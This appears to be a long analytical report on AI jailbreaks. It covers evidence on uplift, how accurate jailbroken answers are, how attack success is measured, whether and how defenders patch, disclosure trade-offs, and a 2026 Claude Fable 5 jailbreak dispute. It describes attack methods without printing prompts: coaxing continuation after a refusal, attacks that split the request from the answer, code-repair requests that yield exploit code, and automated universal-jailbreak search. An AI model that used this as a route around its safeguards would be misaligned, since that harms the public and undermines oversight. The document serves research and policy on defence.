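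In 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that models gave novices much help with a complete hacking attack. By April 2026, public agents could carry out attacks that nearly all the human participants had failed to complete, so a search engine is no longer an adequate comparison. The claim that another model will do the same is true for many simpler attacks, but it was false for the hardest tasks in July 2026, when the best closed models were well ahead of Kimi K3. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores, the gap may have narrowed since then, but Moonshot says it is still behind the best closed models.

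The textbook argument fails for abusive images, for which Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from image models as considerable. A jailbreak of a commercial image generator may add much less for someone who already has an unrestricted model on their own computer. To test this, researchers would need to measure whether a published jailbreak leads more people to make such images, which none of these trials did.

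## Whether jailbroken answers are accurate enough to be useful

In several uplift trials, researchers switched off the model's safeguards. An attacker usually can't do that and uses a jailbreak instead, which may make the answers vague, incomplete or wrong.

If most jailbroken answers are useless, jailbreaks are less dangerous than their success rates suggest. That would also weaken a jailbreaker's claim that each jailbreak is a harmful flaw.

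Accuracy matters less for some outputs, such as threatening messages and fake news stories, which can do harm even if they are entirely false. Most research on answer quality concerns factual questions and instructions, where one mistake can make the whole answer worthless.

### Empty successes

By early 2024, many papers were reporting jailbreaks that worked almost every time. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper had printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreak and read the complete answers, they found no usable information about explosives.

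"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" attributes much of the exaggeration of jailbreaks' effectiveness to how researchers counted successes. Many counted any answer that didn't explicitly refuse. The paper introduces a replacement test, StrongREJECT, with 313 prohibited questions and an automatic grader. The grader gives a refusal 0 and rates any other answer for how specific and how convincing it is. The average of those two ratings is the answer's score, between 0 and 1.

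StrongREJECT checked its grader against five people's ratings of 1,361 answers. An older method, which only searched for refusal phrases, scored the answers an average of 0.48 higher than the people did. The StrongREJECT grader's average score was within about 0.02 of theirs.

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on three models and found that most produced poor answers. But an attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged at least 0.95 on each model.

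To find out why so many answers were poor, they also applied the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training, and to ordinary exam questions that GPT-4o would answer anyway. Neither test involved overcoming refusals, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce quality the most.

A high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence of danger. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so even a perfect answer might add little to what that person could already find. The grader also rates whether an answer is convincing, and a convincing answer can be false.

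### The jailbreak tax

Answers about bombs are hard to mark because the marker needs expertise and can't safely test the instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse either mathematics problems or multiple-choice biology questions.

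For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safeguards. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. Because the odd wording alone might have confused the model, they also wrote versions about odd but harmless subjects such as unicorns. They kept only the problems that the model could solve in the unicorn version.

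They then tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and calculated the jailbreak tax for each:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Original accuracy is the share of questions the model got right before the researchers made it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy is the share it got right among those it answered after the jailbreak.

Suppose a model originally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The researchers make it refuse, and a jailbreak then gets it to answer 50 of the questions. It gets 20 of those 50 right, an accuracy of 40%. The tax is (80 − 40) ÷ 80, or 50%. The attacker is worse off than the tax indicates, because the jailbreak got no answer to the other 50 questions and the attacker doesn't know which 20 answers are right.

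Jailbreaks reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school math problems, but one jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, which would leave it solving about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%, although some of the jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time.

The jailbreaks that reduced accuracy least left the question unchanged, while those that reduced it most used another AI model to rework the request. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training had not destroyed the models' abilities. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. A published success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the answers were accurate.

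They also found that the loss of accuracy was no greater on harder mathematics problems and no smaller for larger Llama models. But their questions all had short answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how accurate long practical instructions would be.

### How researchers decide that a jailbreak worked

Nikolić and colleagues could grade answers because they had chosen harmless questions. Researchers who use harmful questions still have to decide which answers count as successes, and three papers from late 2026 show how much published results depend on that decision.

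In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tried to check whether jailbroken answers were true. Their system, SEAV, uses an AI model to divide an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It also checks whether the steps are in a workable order, then scores whether someone could follow them to achieve the harmful aim.

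SEAV was first tested on 154 answers from models that had set out to give a false answer that looked harmful instead of refusing. A version of StrongREJECT's grader counted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. SEAV counted 42.2%, fewer than the other methods tested but still a lot of false alarms. Nobody separately confirmed that every answer was false.

Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to re-examine answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successes. On three of the benchmarks, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers, mostly for factual mistakes or faulty procedures. It accepted all 77 from the fourth. Published claims based on some benchmarks may therefore be considerably exaggerated, but SEAV accepted about half or more of the sampled answers on each one. The samples from the first three benchmarks had only 49 to 68 answers each, and SEAV may have misjudged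 some of them. It can also accept instructions that are correct but too vague to follow.

SEAV checks answers against the web and accepts a step when it finds published evidence for it, so the answers it approves are likely to consist largely of information that is already public. It might reject a correct step that nobody had published, even though such steps would add the most to what is already freely available.

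Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three ways of calculating the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak works. They tested eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests. One jailbreak ranked first, at 96.0%, when they counted answers without refusal phrases as successes, but last, at 2.7%, when an AI judge applied StrongREJECT's criteria.

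That jailbreak relied on translation. When the researchers read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Taken alone, the 96.0% figure therefore exaggerates how much harmful information the models gave away.

But the AI judge wasn't always the strictest. For another jailbreak, it counted 37.3% of the requests as successes, while a classifier trained on human preferences counted none. Nguyen and colleagues did not establish which was right. They recommend that researchers state what they count as success, give each jailbreak the same number of attempts and check that their evaluators are reliable.

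*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or left an automatic evaluator to decide what was harmful.

They then ran eight common evaluators on the same 2,080 answers. One researcher labelled 1,040 of these by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. The evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040, but nearly all of those were failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. Two evaluators reached opposite conclusions about which of two models was easier to jailbreak, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

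Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to whether success means that the model did what the request asked or that its answer could cause harm. Their own labelling rule mixed the two definitions. It counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

A useless set of weapon instructions is a successful jailbreak under this rule but a failed one under Wu and colleagues' rule. Both rules are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A developer who wants to know whether the safeguards failed should count the useless instructions as a success for the jailbreak. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material, any answer except a refusal is a failure of the safeguards. Someone who wants to know whether the public is in danger should ask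 whether the instructions would work. A jailbreaker who reports a success rate under the first rule as evidence of danger hasn't shown that they would.

### Whether newer models lose less

Jailbreaking now appears to reduce performance only slightly in some of the strongest 2026 models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under a jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without one.

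The 83.0% figure comes from a test in which OpenAI had switched off the systems that block dangerous answers. With those systems on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further work. The UK AI Security Institute found other jailbreaks of the model that also appeared to preserve its abilities. OpenAI worked to block those too, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

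Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models, on harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks they used can't get past the company's current classifiers. Losses tended to be larger on questions that required more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI's hacking tasks also involved long sequences of actions, but the loss there was tiny, so the size of the loss evidently still depends on the jailbreak and the task.

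Even so, these results are a good reason not to rely on jailbroken answers being too poor to cause harm. Both companies would look safer if jailbreaks ruined their models' answers, so they had little incentive to report the opposite. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume that jailbreaks make a model meaningfully less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. Uplift trials run without safeguards may therefore be a fair guide to how much a good jailbreak of a leading model would help someone.

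### What a screenshot can show

A genuine screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a poison disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. The same is true of the disputed screenshots of Fable 5, if they are genuine.

The image may show only part of the answer, as the printed example of GPT-4's bomb instructions did, and it doesn't show how many times the person tried. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a method with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90. An attacker who needs only one answer may not mind making 90 attempts, but someone who needs help with dozens of steps would find such a jailbreak nearly useless.

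Most people who see a screenshot of a jailbroken answer can't tell whether its instructions are correct. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that non-experts struggle to judge whether bomb-making instructions would work. Wan and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they labelled answers. Someone who could program could tell whether code would run, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

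An expert could check a jailbroken answer from a screenshot, but only if the screenshot included the details that would make it dangerous to publish. Blacking out those details is responsible, but it leaves the public with little evidence that the answer was any good. The jailbreaker could still show the full answer privately to the developer or an independent expert, who could then say publicly whether it was accurate and whether it added anything to what is already freely available.

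The age of the model also affects how worried people should be. Readers could reasonably suspect that a frightening answer from a 2023 chatbot was mostly nonsense, but they can't dismiss an answer from a leading 2026 model for that reason, although it may still be wrong.

Jailbreakers can provide better evidence than a screenshot by using Nikolić and colleagues' method. They could run the same jailbreak on several hundred harmless questions with known answers and publish the model's accuracy with and without it, while keeping the prompt private. A small difference would show that the jailbreak leaves the model's general abilities largely intact, though it wouldn't prove that the model's answers about weapons are correct. The results would also be much safer to share than a screenshot.

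## What happens after a jailbreak is published

When someone publishes a working jailbreak, the developer tries to fix the flaw while other people copy the prompt, and some of them may do harm before the fix is ready. Publication may prevent more harm than it causes if the fix is quick and lasting, but it may mostly help attackers if the fix is slow or if people can get around it by slightly changing the prompt.

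### What a fix can be

Banning the accounts that use a jailbreak is quick, but everyone else can still exploit the flaw, and banned users may have other accounts. Former members of Boko Haram told a researcher that they used multiple accounts to get around safeguards (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Developers can update a safety classifier much faster than the model it protects. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag the newest jailbreaks by months or more. They retrained their experimental classifier every week. After the jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic added a classifier and had the model back on the market in less than three weeks. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia.

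The developer also has to decide how much to block. Blocking the exact prompt someone posted stops people who only copy and paste, but anyone who can reword it may get through, as Pliny said he usually could. To close a whole class of weaknesses, the developer has to work out why the prompt succeeded. For example, Anthropic's first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and testers found attacks in which each looked harmless by itself. No list of blocked prompts would have covered every attack of this kind. Anthropic eventually replaced the design with one that checks the request and answer together.

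Companies disagree about how long such repairs take. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and has no disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the work must be long-term. The two sides may partly be talking about different repairs, since teaching a classifier to recognise one kind of attack is much easier than removing the tendency in the model that the attack exploits. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because nobody regularly publishes figures on how long companies take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish these figures for each model.

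### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

The most detailed public evidence that attacks improve defences comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained its classifiers partly on new attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Published techniques could therefore help Anthropic recognise others.

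The fall in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% comes from a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these classifiers. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for the test, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. But it did not revise the prompts after they were blocked, as a human attacker could.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype in a private bounty, and 183 of them spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one technique that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The best participant got six answers when Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to that model's.

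One participant at first appeared to have succeeded. Anthropic then found that its software had kept sending up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Both the error and its fix were ordinary, and the company might have missed the error if it had tested only the classifier.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be released. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version used 23.7% more computing than the model alone and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but if it is accurate, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

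In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so no participant lost a working technique to a fix. The result shows how long the classifiers held without repairs, but it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic could have repaired them.

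Participants in both exercises sent their attempts to Anthropic, so the results support inviting people to attack a model more strongly than they support posting working prompts publicly. Known techniques contributed to the training data, but private reports of the same techniques could have helped Anthropic's classifiers just as much. The main advantage of publication here is that other companies and independent researchers can use the techniques too.

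### Whether the next system was better

After the challenge, Anthropic kept testing and redesigning its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs by the number of serious flaws testers found. A flaw counted as serious if one technique got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

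| Design | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks requests and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Reads each answer with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Screens everything cheaply, then checks suspicious exchanges | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Also uses signals from inside the model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

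The last design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where it only flagged conversations, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cheap and accurate classifiers matter for the race because a company can afford to run them on every conversation and can block more kinds of attack before ordinary users start to complain.

The evidence that the last design is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were no harder to break than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming the attempts were independent. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

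No tester found a universal jailbreak of the last design in about 1,736 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty participants had found none, so a company that relied only on its bounty would have overestimated the system's safety.

The UK AI Security Institute also found improvement when it compared two models released six months apart. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer model as the older one. The institute has still found flaws in every system it has tested.

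0DIN, which runs a bounty business, tests each new model against its collection of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the number that worked on three of Anthropic's models:

- Claude Opus 4.7: 130
- Claude Opus 4.8: 91
- Claude Fable 5: 11

0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access, so the last number is a minimum, and Hall expected it to rise. 0DIN also sells a tool that scans models for known jailbreaks, so it benefits if customers believe that its collection is useful and that new models still have flaws.

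The fall from 130 to 91 is more reliable than the fall to 11, but neither shows that publication caused it. Anthropic could have fixed many of these jailbreaks because 0DIN reported them privately, or blocked them with broader safeguards without knowing about each one. And a model that resists last year's prompts may still be vulnerable to new ones.

### How long fixes last

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a jailbreak classifier becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained a classifier on those from the first month. It missed about 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to different prompts.

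Weekly retraining largely solved the problem. The researchers had the classifier label each week's new prompts, then trained it on its own labels. When they set it to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. This worked as well as training it on labels from people. The results suggest that a company can keep up with popular jailbreaks without paying people to label prompts, as long as the jailbreaks change gradually.

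However, the classifier had an easier task than a commercial one. About 3,000 of the jailbreak examples came from only 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a public website where users voted for the prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate how often people had used each prompt. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or try to get around it. The data therefore show how the popularity of public jailbreaks changed in 2023, without establishing how well weekly retraining would stop a determined attacker.

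Users of JailbreakChat could find its most popular prompt in seconds, but anyone building a classifier to detect jailbreaks could also copy the whole collection. This is some evidence that defenders learn from published attacks. The argument applies best to well-known prompts, because the retrained classifier could still label new kinds of attack as harmless. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for such cases, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks answers to other harmful questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds that the classifier had missed.

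Attackers who adapt are a harder test for patches. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. The only feedback it needs is whether the system blocks each attempt. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers. Automation makes patches less durable, because software can start searching for a new jailbreak as soon as the old one stops working.

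A new version of a model can also be easier to attack than the one before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The attacks obtained 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, though the newer model faced half as many families of attack. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers but resisted the most effective family of attacks 89% of the time. Although the totals don't reliably show how often each model fails, they are a good reason to test every new version instead of assuming that old fixes still work.

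Fixes may also fail to spread from one company to another. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

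Some of the successful attacks used public techniques, and FAR.AI says other companies were already using defences against every weakness it found. This weakens the claim that disclosure gets flaws fixed, because two of the four developers had not protected their models well against techniques that were already public. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attack techniques, and says a skilled attacker could probably find more ways to get past the models' defences.

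Even a well-defended model may block harmful requests on some subjects much better than on others. A speaker in FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks* says that companies have put most of their effort into a subset of harmful requests. As a result, a model can do well in official tests, and users can still share screenshots of it producing offensive text soon after release. The company may decide that such a flaw isn't worth fixing.

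### A safety case that depends on quick repairs

Even if no safeguard lasts, a company can argue that it will repair each one before anyone does serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical company might make this argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

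It would proceed as follows:

1. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how long each answer takes them.
2. The company adds time for obstacles such as account bans, which it tests separately.
3. It estimates how many attackers would give up when faced with that much work, and how much harm the others would do.
4. It compares the result with the harm that would happen if it had never released the model.
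5. It keeps testing after release and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the forecast reaches the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access to the model.

The company also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks from its bounty, its own monitoring and the internet. It buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. A prompt posted on Reddit would therefore enter the training data within about a day.

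Speed matters in this example because Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If the company blocks a jailbreak after one day, the novice loses the model's help early and has to find another technique. The same fix would do much less to stop someone who needed only one answer and got it before the jailbreak was blocked.

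The argument could fail in several places. Some real companies would struggle to retrain a leading model every day, although they could update a classifier that often. A daily update might block only the published wording of a jailbreak. The example also allows a month for larger corrections, a figure Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily. A company that responded more slowly would need stronger initial safeguards or a lower estimate of the harm attackers could do in the meantime.

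Publishing a jailbreak alerts the model's developer to a flaw, but it also cuts the time attackers need to find one from perhaps dozens of hours to a few minutes. In Anthropic's tests of its first classifier design, the four techniques that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find. Anyone who copied one from a website would have saved most of that work.

### Who uses published jailbreaks

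Many people who try to get around a refusal have ordinary reasons. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults in June and July 2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. These were the reasons, as shares of all 906 people:

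- exploring the chatbot's capabilities and limits: 14.2%
- entertainment: 13.4%
- looking for specific information: 13.2%

People could give more than one reason. One person was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking so broadly that rewording a question after a refusal could count. Their survey didn't distinguish people who copied a published prompt from those who wrote their own. It also had no answer option for people who wanted to do harm, and few would have admitted to it. The results show that trying to get past a refusal is common and usually isn't a sign of criminal intent, but they don't show what proportion of the people who copy published jailbreaks are dangerous.

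More direct evidence that hostile groups copy public prompts comes from a January 2025 Google report on how hackers, including state-backed groups, had used its Gemini chatbot. Fortune (2025) describes one group that entered several publicly available jailbreak prompts to try to make Gemini write malicious code. Attempts to use such prompts failed, according to TechTarget, and Google's researchers saw no original or persistent attacks of this type.

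This case supports both sides, because published jailbreaks gave hostile users something to try, but Gemini's safeguards withstood them. However, Google was reporting on its own product and could count only the attempts it noticed. Well-known prompts are the easiest to notice and block, so the attempts that succeeded may have been the least likely to appear in the report.

Other attackers build their own tools and keep them private. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people in a lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. It accused the network of using stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altering what the services would do and selling access to them. Microsoft said the buyers made fake sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Its account is mainly evidence of a private business built on stolen access. Even if nobody had published a jailbreak, the network would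 still have had its own software and a reason to keep improving it.

Criminals also sell jailbroken models as if they were new products. In February 2026 Google described an underground market for such services, including one called Xanthorox, which was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. These sellers have reason to keep their methods secret because a company that learns of a jailbreak may block it. A published jailbreak could hurt their business by giving the method away or getting it fixed, but it could also give them free material for the next version.

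Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. State-linked groups sometimes get help from AI models by posing as security experts. They don't need a published jailbreak for this, because anyone can invent a false identity and change it if the model refuses. But published examples may have taught some groups that this works.

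A worrying recent account comes from Antonia Jülich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders in Nigeria. Both factions of Boko Haram have set up AI units.

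These interviews are evidence that at least one violent organisation teaches jailbreaking. They don't establish whether the trainers used published prompts, or whether the chatbots' answers made any attack more successful. Published jailbreaks would be an obvious source of teaching material. An organisation with its own trainers could also adapt a published prompt after developers block it, so it may benefit from publication for longer than a casual user would.

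None of these cases shows a published jailbreak causing a serious attack. That is weak evidence that publication is safe, because investigators rarely find out where an attacker's prompt came from. The cases do suggest that the most capable attackers depend least on published jailbreaks.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose 200 people want to misuse a model. Twenty already have a certain jailbreak because they found it themselves, and the other 180 will use it only if someone publishes it. The company fixes the flaw 5 days after publication, but needs 90 days to find and fix it if nobody tells the company.

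An attacker-day is one attacker having a working jailbreak for one day. Suppose there are 200 potential attackers. If someone publishes a jailbreak and the company fixes it in 5 days, all 200 can use it for those 5 days, or 1,000 attacker-days. If the finder says nothing, 20 people can use it for 90 days, or 1,800 attacker-days, so publishing is better than silence in this example. But if the finder reports the flaw privately and the company fixes it just as quickly, 20 people can use it for 5 days, or only 100 attacker-days.

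The table shows what happens when one of these invented numbers changes.

| Change | Publish | Say nothing | Report privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
| The fix takes 10 days after publication | 2,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
| Only 5 of the 200 people already have the jailbreak | 1,000 | 450 | 25 |
| The company takes 60 days to act on a private report | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 15 of the 20 skilled attackers can revive the jailbreak until day 90 | 2,275 | 1,800 | 1,375 |

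Publishing a jailbreak is no better than staying silent if the fix takes more than 9 days, or if fewer than 12 people already have the jailbreak. It is worse than staying silent if enough skilled attackers can revive the jailbreak after the fix.

Whether it is better to publish a jailbreak or report it privately depends mostly on how the company treats reports. In this example, publishing lets ten times as many people use the jailbreak but gets it fixed in 5 days, so publishing is better only if the company would take more than 50 days to fix it after a private report. A company that ignores private reports can easily take that long.

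Nobody knows the real numbers, but FAR.AI's results suggest how they might differ between companies. If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for $58, many people who want one can already get it, and publishing another adds little. Grok's maker, xAI, had also sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's private report. A published jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could save an attacker thousands of dollars, and the developers of those models run programmes that accept private reports, so the argument for publishing is much weaker.

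The calculation assumes every attacker is equally dangerous, which could make publication look safer than it is. One competent person who gets help with a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of people asking for rude jokes. It also assumes the harm ends when the company fixes the weakness, but anyone who saved a useful answer can keep it. However, it leaves out the benefit of a fix that also protects later models, which could be large if the company fixes a whole class of weaknesses.

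To pressure slow companies, FAR.AI named the two models that were cheap to break and published the estimated cost of breaking them, but held back some of its attacks. An attacker can use even this information to choose which model to try first, so publishing it carries some risk until the company behind that model improves its safeguards.

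## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government's response to a jailbreak forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic defended itself with the availability argument, which people more often use to defend those who publish jailbreaks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and described it as a "Mythos-class" model that it had "made safe for general use". The company had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers meant to block access to that ability. Requests they flag go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private companies had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

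Pliny the Liberator and a team at Amazon each soon said they had jailbroken the model. Pliny announced it publicly, while the Amazon team told Anthropic privately. Only Amazon's report led to the shutdown.

### Pliny's claim

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny announced on X, shortly after Fable 5's release, that he had "liberated" the model. He posted screenshots of its answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

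Anthropic denied that he had jailbroken its safety systems. It said he had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the classifiers, which run separately. The company also concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

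Some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8, since Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to it, but Anthropic did not name the other source in the reply SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing one as a security risk.

The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. If it means any way around a model's trained refusals, Pliny had one. Anthropic used the word only for techniques that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Under that definition, getting a model to repeat public information is not a jailbreak, so Anthropic's definition already included the availability argument.

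Pliny's screenshots couldn't show whether the classifiers had failed, and only Anthropic could check its records. He may well have got past some of the safeguards, since 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on the model before Anthropic withdrew it.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

The Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards with an ordinary request to repair code. The model identified several vulnerabilities, and for one of them it wrote code showing how to exploit it. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

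Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the report reached the White House. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

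Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. It is unclear why its researchers were testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

Anthropic and the government disagree about some of what happened on Friday 12 June. This sequence combines their accounts, in US Eastern time:

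- Morning: officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios.
- 1 p.m.: the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source at the company said officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, and other reports quote a company source as saying there had been no earlier warning.
- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models.
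- About 10 p.m.: users lost access.

The controls required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

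Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### A developer makes the availability argument

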